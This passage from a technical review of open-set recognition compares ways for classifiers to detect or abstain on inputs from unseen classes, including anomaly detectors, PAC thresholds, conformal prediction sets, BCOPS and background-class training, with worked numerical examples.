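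The forest's advantage in Dey and colleagues' tests was on inputs far from the training data, and it may not hold for withheld classes. On images, a convolutional network may have better features than a forest for telling a withheld class from the known ones, even if its confidence is less reliable far from the training data.

### Does accuracy on known classes predict detection?

Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Open-Set Recognition*, propose that a classifier's accuracy on known classes largely predicts how well it detects inputs that belong to none of them. They found a strong correlation between the two across network architectures and training losses, on the standard benchmarks and on ImageNet. With the more careful training described earlier, their simple largest-logit detector matched the best methods of the time on several benchmarks. One explanation for the link, from the familiarity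 hypothesis, is that novel objects often lack the detailed features that separate known classes.

Part of the link between accuracy and AUROC can arise without any change in how the classifier treats novel inputs. Suppose every novel input has an uncertainty score of 50, every correctly classified known input scores below 50 and every misclassified one scores above it. With 80 percent accuracy on known inputs, the AUROC is 0.80. If better training raises accuracy to 95 percent, the AUROC rises to 0.95, even though every novel input still scores 50. The improvement is useful because fewer known inputs now have higher uncertainty scores than novel ones, but it comes entirely from better classification of the known classes.

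The correlation between known-class accuracy and novelty detection is less reliable across different types of model. In the study of bacteria, nearest neighbours were more accurate than the convolutional network on new strains of known species but clearly worse at detecting novel species. Wu and colleagues say that in-context foundation models lead tabular benchmarks, but one such model's confidence detected withheld classes little better than chance. These results don't contradict Vaze and colleagues, who compared neural networks with one another on images, but they do show that a developer should not choose between a forest and a network on known-class accuracy alone.

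Vaze and colleagues found that the best existing method also improved when they raised its known-class accuracy, leaving only a marginal difference between it and the simple detector. Some of the apparent progress in detection may therefore have come from better classifiers. Differences in accuracy would also complicate any future comparison of forests and convolutional networks. On the bacterial spectra, the forest was almost five points less accurate than the network on known species. If it had also done worse on novel species, the cause could have been its trees, its features or its lower accuracy, and only a comparison at equal accuracy could rule out the last.

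## Methods built to abstain on new classes

A classifier needs information other than its class probabilities to recognise an input that belongs to none of the known classes. Researchers have used distances from the training data, unlabelled inputs collected where the classifier will be used, the number of rare labels, and examples of classes that nobody needs to recognise. Each of these depends on an assumption about the novel inputs that may be false.

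### An anomaly detector in front of the classifier

Fern and Dietterich proposed a two-stage design in which an anomaly detector screens every input before the classifier labels it. The design assumes that inputs from novel classes are statistical outliers.

*A Meta-Analysis of the Anomaly Detection Problem* (Emmott, Das and colleagues, 2015) describes how the Oregon State team built the 25,685 test sets on which isolation forest came out slightly ahead. The team started from 19 public data sets and ran eight detectors on each test set. The detectors were isolation forest, the two boundary methods that did badly, two methods that estimate the density of the data, two that compare each point with its nearest neighbours, and LODA. LODA projects the data onto many random lines and looks for points in sparsely filled parts of the resulting histograms.

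At each step, isolation forest picks a feature at random and splits the data at a random value between the lowest and highest in the current group. The points it isolates in the fewest splits get the highest anomaly scores. If the only feature is height, and the data contain dogs of 20 to 80 centimetres and one horse of 160, the first split has an 80/140, or 57 percent, chance of falling between 80 and 160 centimetres and isolating the horse immediately. A fox of 40 centimetres is within the dogs' height range, so it takes as many splits to isolate as they do.

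The horse is easy to find here because it was in the data when the forest chose its splits. In the Oregon State tests, each detector likewise received an unlabelled mixture of normal and anomalous points and had to rank them. A forest trained only on known classes would place every split between 20 and 80 centimetres, so the horse would get the same score as the tallest dog.

On 41 percent of the test sets, none of the eight detectors had an AUROC significantly better than a random ranking, at a strict significance level of 0.001. This happened more often when the anomalies closely resembled normal points, rising from 28 percent of the easiest sets to 75 percent of the hardest. Emmott and colleagues measured the resemblance with a classifier trained on the true labels, which estimated how easily each point could be mistaken for one of the other group.

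These figures probably overstate how hard it is to detect a typical novel class, because where a data set had many classes, the researchers looked for the division into normal and anomalous classes that was hardest to learn. When anomalies made up 0.1 percent of the points, all detectors failed on 73 percent of the sets, compared with 24 percent when they made up 5 percent. But a set had at most 6,000 points, so at the lower rate it contained six anomalies or fewer, which made statistical significance hard to reach. Even so, the dependence on resemblance suggests that a detector would have trouble noticing a new breed of dog.

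### Setting the threshold with unlabelled data

A detector's scores can flag novel inputs only once a threshold is set. *Open Category Detection with PAC Guarantees* (Liu, Garrepalli, Dietterich, Fern et al., 2018) gives a method for choosing a threshold that limits the share of novel inputs the detector misses. The limit is "probably approximately correct" (PAC), meaning that it holds with a chosen probability and up to a chosen error. This Liu is not the Liu behind the energy score.

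The method needs a clean sample of known classes, an unlabelled sample that mixes known and novel inputs, and the share s of novel inputs in the mixture. Let F₀(u) be the fraction of known inputs with an anomaly score of at most u, and let Fₐ(u) and Fₘ(u) be the same fractions for novel inputs and for the mixture. Since the mixture consists of known and novel inputs in the proportions 1 − s and s,

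Fₘ(u) = (1 − s) F₀(u) + s Fₐ(u).

Solving for the unknown term gives

Fₐ(u) = (Fₘ(u) − (1 − s) F₀(u)) / s.

The developer has both samples, so they can estimate Fₐ, the score distribution of the novel inputs, without knowing which inputs are novel. To catch 95 percent of the novel inputs, the developer picks the highest threshold at which the estimated Fₐ is at most 0.05 and raises an alarm for every score above it.

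In this invented example, a fifth of the pictures in the mixture are novel. The last two columns show what happens if the developer overestimates that share.

| Threshold u | F₀: known at or below u | Fₘ: mixture at or below u | Fₐ with s = 0.20 (correct) | Fₐ with s = 0.21 | Fₐ with s = 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.48 | 0 | 0.03 | 0.20 |
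| 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.30 |
| 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.45 |

With the correct share of novel pictures, 0.20, the threshold is 0.50. Among 1,000 pictures, the detector raises alarms for 190 of the 200 novel ones and 160 of the 800 known ones. A developer who assumes a share of 0.21 has to lower the threshold to 0.40, which doubles the false alarm rate from 20 to 40 percent. With an assumed share of 0.30, the threshold falls to 0.20 and 85 percent of known pictures trigger an alarm. Too low an estimate is worse, because it breaks the guarantee. If the developer assumes 0.15, the formula gives a negative value at a threshold of 0.60, so the rule accepts that threshold, and a fifth of the novel pictures raise no alarm.

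Liu and colleagues prove that an upper bound on the share is enough, provided that known inputs do not tend to score higher than the mixture. They also calculate how much data the guarantee requires. Let q be the fraction of novel inputs that the rule aims to miss, ε an extra error allowed for sampling noise, and δ the probability that the guarantee fails. If the clean and mixed samples each contain n inputs, and

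n > ½ ln(2 / (1 − √(1 − δ))) × (1/ε)² × ((2 − s)/s)²,

then with probability at least 1 − δ the detector catches at least 1 − q − ε of the novel inputs. With q, ε and δ all at 0.05, a novel share of 20 percent requires about 70,800 inputs in each sample. A share of 1 percent requires about 35 million, because dividing by a small s magnifies every sampling error in the estimate of Fₐ.

Much smaller samples were enough in simulations. With 1,000 inputs per sample, a novel share of 20 percent and a target detection rate of 95 percent, the method detected 94.9 percent of novel inputs on average, with a false alarm rate of 1.8 percent. With 100 inputs per sample and a novel share of 1 percent, the mixture contained about one novel input on average, and the detection rate fell to 71 percent.

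The guarantee covers detection but not false alarms, which depend on the quality of the detector. On six public data sets, isolation forest had false alarm rates between 3.6 and 26.9 percent. It did worse on handwritten digits, with 1, 3 and 7 as the known classes. For Tiny ImageNet, a collection of small photographs, the researchers used the maximum softmax probability of a network trained on 200 classes and treated 800 other classes as new. The target was again 95 percent.

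| Data | Novel share | Novel inputs detected | Known inputs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 10% | 97.1% | 40.4% |
| Handwritten digits | 40% | 95.7% | 33.4% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 10% | 90.2% | 62.0% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 40% | 94.8% | 66.9% |

The Tiny ImageNet classifier could therefore reach its target only by rejecting about two thirds of the photographs it was meant to label. A developer can find this out before relying on the system, because the false alarm rate is easy to measure on known inputs.

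The main objection to the method is that nobody may know the share of novel inputs. A biologist who has sampled the same streams for years can probably give a reasonable range, but the example above shows how much a cautious bound can raise the false alarm rate. In the experiments, overstating the share by at most one percentage point also raised the false alarm rate on the six public data sets, by up to 33.6 points. Liu and colleagues left open how to estimate the upper bound reliably.

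The method also assumes that later novel inputs come from the same distribution as those in the mixture, although their share may change. If the mixture contains leaves and worms, the guarantee does not extend to an insect species that reaches the stream a year later. The researchers also rule out adversarial uses, because an opponent can choose inputs unlike any in the mixture.

### Prediction sets from class densities

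A conformal predictor can also abstain without a separate detector if it uses the density of inputs within each class, as *Cautious Deep Learning* does. For each class separately, the developer:

1. splits the labelled examples of the class in two;
2. fits a density to one part;
3. computes the density at each example in the other part, and sets the threshold so that 95 percent of these values lie above it.

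The prediction set for a new input contains every class whose density at that input reaches the threshold for that class.

Suppose huskies and Labradors are equally common, and a picture has a density of 0.0004 under "husky" and 0.00001 under "Labrador". The probability of "husky" is 0.0004/0.00041, or about 98 percent. But if 95 percent of the pictures of each breed have densities above 0.01 under their own label, this picture is far less typical than almost any picture of either breed, so its prediction set is empty.

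A threshold on class probabilities tends to produce empty sets for the wrong inputs. It excludes every label most easily when the classes are equally probable, which is when the set should contain all the labels. A threshold on class densities instead gives several labels to an input that is typical of several classes, and the empty set to an input that is typical of none.

The coverage guarantee holds for any density estimate, and good results require only that the estimate ranks inputs in roughly the right order. Each class has its own density and threshold, so a developer can add or remove a class without retraining the others.

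The drawback is that the method distinguishes poorly between known classes. In a test on ImageNet, researchers took 2,048 features from the convolutional network Xception and fitted a density to each of the 1,000 classes. Choosing the class with the highest density gave the right label for 72.1 percent of validation images, compared with 79 percent for the network itself. When the method was set to include the correct label only half the time, its prediction sets still contained 2.7 labels on average, and 25.2 percent of them were empty. All of these images belonged to known classes, so the method would have wrongly flagged a quarter of them as new.

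One reason is that a density fitted to a single class gives as much weight to features that don't separate that class from the others as to features that do. The researchers suggest subtracting a multiple of the other classes' densities. On the Iris data, this produced boundaries much like those of an ordinary classifier but left distant regions unassigned to any class.

### Comparing each class with the inputs to be labelled

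Guan and Tibshirani (2019), in *Prediction and outlier detection in classification problems*, address the same weakness with unlabelled data. Their method, BCOPS (balanced and conformal optimized prediction sets), needs the batch of inputs that the classifier is going to label. For each known class k, it trains a binary classifier to separate labelled examples of the class from the unlabelled batch. The output of this classifier estimates

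v_k(x) = f_k(x) / (f_k(x) + f_test(x)),

where f_k is the density of class k and f_test is the density of the batch.

Suppose the batch contains huskies, Labradors and foxes. At a typical husky, the "husky" density might be 0.06 and the batch density 0.03, which gives v = 0.67. At a typical fox, the "husky" density might be 0.001 and the batch density 0.02, which gives v = 0.05. The fox gets a low value for every breed because animals like it are common in the batch but almost absent from the labelled examples.

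BCOPS then turns these values into prediction sets. It splits both the labelled data and the batch in half, trains on one half of each and evaluates on the other, then swaps them. An input's prediction set includes a class unless the input's value for that class is among the lowest 5 percent of values for the class's labelled examples. The sets therefore include the true class for at least 95 percent of inputs from each known class, whatever binary classifier the developer uses, as long as that class's examples follow the same distribution in the batch as in the training data.

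Guan and Tibshirani compared BCOPS with density-based sets and with sets based on a random forest's ordinary class probabilities, which they call in-sample ratio sets. Their simulation had two known classes that differed in one of ten measurements. A third of the 1,500 test inputs were novel and differed from the known classes in another measurement. The required coverage was 95 percent for each known class.

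| Method | Abstention on novel inputs | Known inputs given only the correct label |
|---|---|---|
| Density of each class | 46% | 57% |
| Ordinary class probabilities (forest) | 20% | 94% |
| BCOPS (forest) | 84% | 95% |

The last two rows use the same learning algorithm, so the rise from 20 to 84 percent comes from the change in what the forest was trained to do. The measurement that set the novel inputs apart did not help with the ordinary forest's training task. In BCOPS, it helped to separate each known class from the batch, so the forest learned to use it.

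A larger and more realistic test used network traffic. The known classes were normal connections and two kinds of attack, and about 3.5 percent of the test data were other kinds of attack. An ordinary random forest correctly labelled nearly all known traffic but labelled more than half of the new attacks as normal. BCOPS, also using a random forest, abstained on 97.3 percent of the new attacks and correctly labelled 99.94 percent of known traffic.

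On handwritten digits, with 0 to 5 known and 6 to 9 novel, BCOPS did best on the novel digits and slightly worse than the ordinary forest's class probabilities on the known ones. The ordinary forest also beat the density method on novel digits. Unlike in the simulation, the features that separate the known classes were also useful for recognising novel ones.

The developer can also estimate the abstention rate on novel inputs without labelling any of them. Suppose a batch of 1,000 inputs gets 188 empty sets, and 800 of the inputs belong to known classes. If 4 percent of labelled examples from those classes get an empty set, the known inputs account for about 32 of the 188. The other 156 or so come from the 200 novel inputs, an abstention rate of about 78 percent.

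This calculation needs the share of each known class in the batch. Guan and Tibshirani estimate it from regions where that class is common and where they assume novel inputs never occur. If some novel inputs fall in those regions, the method counts them as known and underestimates the novel share. The estimated novel share could help to set the PAC threshold, but it is not a guaranteed upper bound on the true share.

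BCOPS can learn to recognise foxes because the batch contains foxes. It helps much less when a classifier must label each picture as it arrives, because the first fox arrives before any batch contains one. Guan and Tibshirani leave single new inputs to future work. BCOPS can also have trouble when known classes change. If a new camera alters the look of every picture, the binary classifiers can separate huskies in the training pictures from huskies in the new ones, and BCOPS may abstain on both huskies and foxes.

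Labelling errors weaken the method even when its coverage stays high. In *Effects of label noise on the classification of outlier observations*, de Farias and de Castro (2025) replaced a growing share of the training labels with random ones, in two simulations and on the handwritten digits. Average coverage on the digits almost never fell below 95 percent. But in all three experiments, abstention on novel inputs dropped sharply within the first 10 percent of noise and recovered only at higher noise levels.

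The way BCOPS sets its thresholds may explain this. Suppose 10 percent of the pictures labelled "husky" actually show Labradors. The Labradors get low values for "husky", so they fill the bottom of the list that sets the threshold. To keep 95 percent of the pictures labelled "husky", the method has to accept half of the Labradors, and a threshold that low will also accept many foxes. Pictures from known classes still get their correct label, often along with wrong ones, so coverage stays high. De Farias and de Castro likewise suspect that the sets included most or all of the labels.

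Public data sets also contain labelling errors, as Larson and Leach's audit of RVL-CDIP showed. But these errors are rarely random, so the size of the drop could differ.

### A joker for labels not yet seen

If new classes turn up regularly in the labelled data, their past appearances indicate how likely another new class is. *Conformal Inference for Open-Set and Imbalanced Classification*, by Xie and colleagues, builds on this idea with prediction sets that can contain a "joker", a symbol that stands for every label not yet in the data. A set that includes the joker covers any new label.

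To decide when it can leave the joker out, the method computes a p-value, a number that is unlikely to be small if the next label is new. The simplest version is

p = (labels seen once + 1) / (n + 1),

where n is the number of labelled examples. If a biologist has identified 999 insects, and 49 species have occurred exactly once, then p = 50/1,000 = 0.05.

This works because the insects are exchangeable, so any of the 1,000 was equally likely to come last. If the last insect belongs to a new species, then it and the 49 insects whose species had been seen once are each the only one of their species among the 1,000. The chance that the last insect is one of these 50 is 5 percent. The formula is close to a classical estimate by Good and Turing, which puts the probability of a new species at the number of species seen once divided by n.

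The developer divides the total allowed error rate between mistakes about known labels and mistakes about whether the label is new. Suppose the developer allots 0.02 to new labels that the set fails to cover. Since 0.05 is above 0.02, the biologist's sets must include the joker. With an allowance of 0.05, they could omit it.

This simplest p-value is the same for every new insect, so either every set contains the joker or none does. A better version also uses a familiarity score, which is high for an insect that resembles species seen at least twice. Its numerator is one plus the number of once-seen insects that score at least as high as the new one. If nine of the 49 do, p = 10/1,000 = 0.01, and the set can omit the joker. If all 49 do, p stays at 0.05 and the joker remains.

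A second test checks for strong evidence in the data that the label is new. If it finds such evidence, and the first test has not ruled out a new label, the set contains only the joker, which amounts to abstaining. Otherwise the joker appears beside known labels as a warning that the label may be new.

Xie and colleagues tested the method on simulated data with 2,000 labelled examples and on photographs of 2,000 randomly chosen celebrities. They used between 2,000 and 6,000 labelled photographs, so the test set included many people who were missing from the labelled data. Standard conformal prediction fell short of its 80 percent target when there were few labelled photographs. The new method met the target at every sample size and used the joker less as the number of unseen people fell. It also worked better when people with only one labelled photograph always went into the training set,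 since a classifier cannot learn a face that appears only in the calibration data.

The experiments show that the joker can restore overall coverage, which is different from detecting individual novel inputs. In the simulations, the automatic division of the error budget gave nothing to the second test, so no set consisted of the joker alone. When new labels were rarest, at about 0.6 percent of test inputs, the method always omitted the joker and missed every new label. This is consistent with the 90 percent coverage target, which allows errors on up to 10 percent of inputs. The best-performing version adjusts the error budget to the data and lacks the basic version's exact guarantee.

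The method is unsuitable for classes that are systematically missing from the labelled data. Suppose a developer has 999 pictures of four dog breeds, with more than 200 of each. No label occurs only once, so p = 1/1,000, and the method can omit the joker even with a very small error budget. If users then send pictures of foxes, the method returns a set of dog breeds for each one. Deliberately withholding a class in an experiment has the same effect, because it breaks exchangeability.

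### Forests with a distance, and kernels in place of flat regions

Other researchers change what a forest or network computes. Raw proximity is not enough to detect novel inputs, because a forest's outermost leaves extend outward without limit. The 160-centimetre horse had a proximity of 1 to the tallest dog, so no proximity threshold can separate the two.

In *Open Set Recognition for Random Forest*, Feng and Pasquali add a learned distance to the forest. Distance learning adjusts the weight of each measurement so that examples of the same class lie close together and those of different classes lie far apart. Unlike proximity, this distance keeps growing as an input moves away from the training data in any direction with a positive weight.

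The distance also needs a cutoff, which developers can set using extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that describes the largest or smallest values in a sample. It helps estimate how rare a distance would be even if no known example lies that far out. Suppose 5 percent of known examples lie more than 10 units from their class, and those examples exceed 10 units by an average of 2. If this tail falls off exponentially, about 0.25 percent of known examples (0.05 × e⁻³) lie beyond 16 units. A developer willing to reject one known input in 400 can set the cutoff there.

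Feng and Pasquali report better results than existing distance-based methods on simulated and real data. However, the cutoff controls only how often the classifier rejects inputs from known classes. The classifier will still accept a novel class that lies 8 units from a known one, however precisely the developer has estimated the tail. The learned weights can make this worse, because they give more influence to measurements that separate the known classes and may shrink the one that distinguishes the novel class.

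Dey and colleagues' kernel density forests and networks use kernels instead of a cutoff. They start from a trained forest or ReLU network and keep its division of the input space into regions. In each region that contains training examples, they replace the forest's constant function or the network's linear one with a Gaussian kernel, a bell-shaped bump that is high near the examples and falls towards zero with distance. The bumps for each class add up to its density.

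A classifier can stay confident even as the class densities fall far from the training data, because its probabilities depend on the ratio of those densities. If the "husky" density is 10⁻¹² and the "Labrador" density is 10⁻²⁰, the probability of "husky" is still almost 1. Adding a small constant such as 10⁻⁶ to both densities lowers that probability to almost exactly 0.5. Near the training data, where the densities are much larger, the constant makes no practical difference.

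This corrects the parent models' main fault on inputs far from the training data, where both forests and networks stayed close to full confidence in the two-class simulations. Dey and colleagues report that the kernel versions are better calibrated on such inputs and mostly keep or improve the original model's accuracy. The gain should be smaller for a withheld class. If a fox falls in a region full of huskies, it lies under their kernels, so the model remains confident in "husky". The kernels cannot separate animals that the parent model treats as alike, because the regions come from that model.

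### Training on classes that nobody needs to recognise

A network can learn better features for recognising novelty if its training data includes background classes, which are classes outside its list of labels. Dhamija and colleagues proposed a training loss for this purpose in *Reducing Network Agnostophobia*. For a known input, the loss is the usual −ln p, where p is the probability of the correct class. For a background input, it is the average of −ln p over all K known classes. This average is lowest when every class has probability 1/K, so training pushes the network towards maximum uncertainty on background inputs.

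If a network that classifies four dog breeds gives each breed a probability of 0.25 for a background picture of a cat, the loss is ln 4, or 1.39. If it gives "husky" 0.97 and the other breeds 0.01 each, the loss is 3.46. A second version of the method also pushes the feature vectors before the final layer towards zero length for background inputs and above a minimum length for known inputs, so that unfamiliar inputs activate few features.

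The approach addresses the cause of the problem, which is that ordinary training never penalises a confident answer to an input from a class outside the training list. It also fits the familiarity hypothesis and the earlier experiment in which 80 additional training classes improved detection.

The main objection is that new classes that appear after training may not resemble the background. The mosquito classifier of Goodwin and colleagues did worse on species absent from all training than on the "unknown" species used in training. Li and colleagues trained a network with cups and skyscrapers as background, and it failed on hamsters. For a dog-breed classifier, pictures of wolves, foxes and unlisted breeds would therefore be more useful as background than pictures of furniture.

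A developer without background data can train the network by treating some of the known classes as novel. With ten breeds, each round of training treats seven as known and the other three as novel, and rewards the network for accepting the seven and rejecting the three. The split changes each round, so the network has to learn a general way to recognise an unfamiliar breed. A developer can also use such rounds to choose a threshold, as long as the rounds exclude the classes in the final test.

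Simulating new classes by withholding known ones assumes that future classes will differ from the known ones much as the known classes differ from one another. That may be reasonable for an eleventh breed, but less so for a fox or a blurred photograph. Wu and colleagues' results also depended heavily on which class they withheld, so a threshold tuned on one simulated split may perform quite differently on the next new class.
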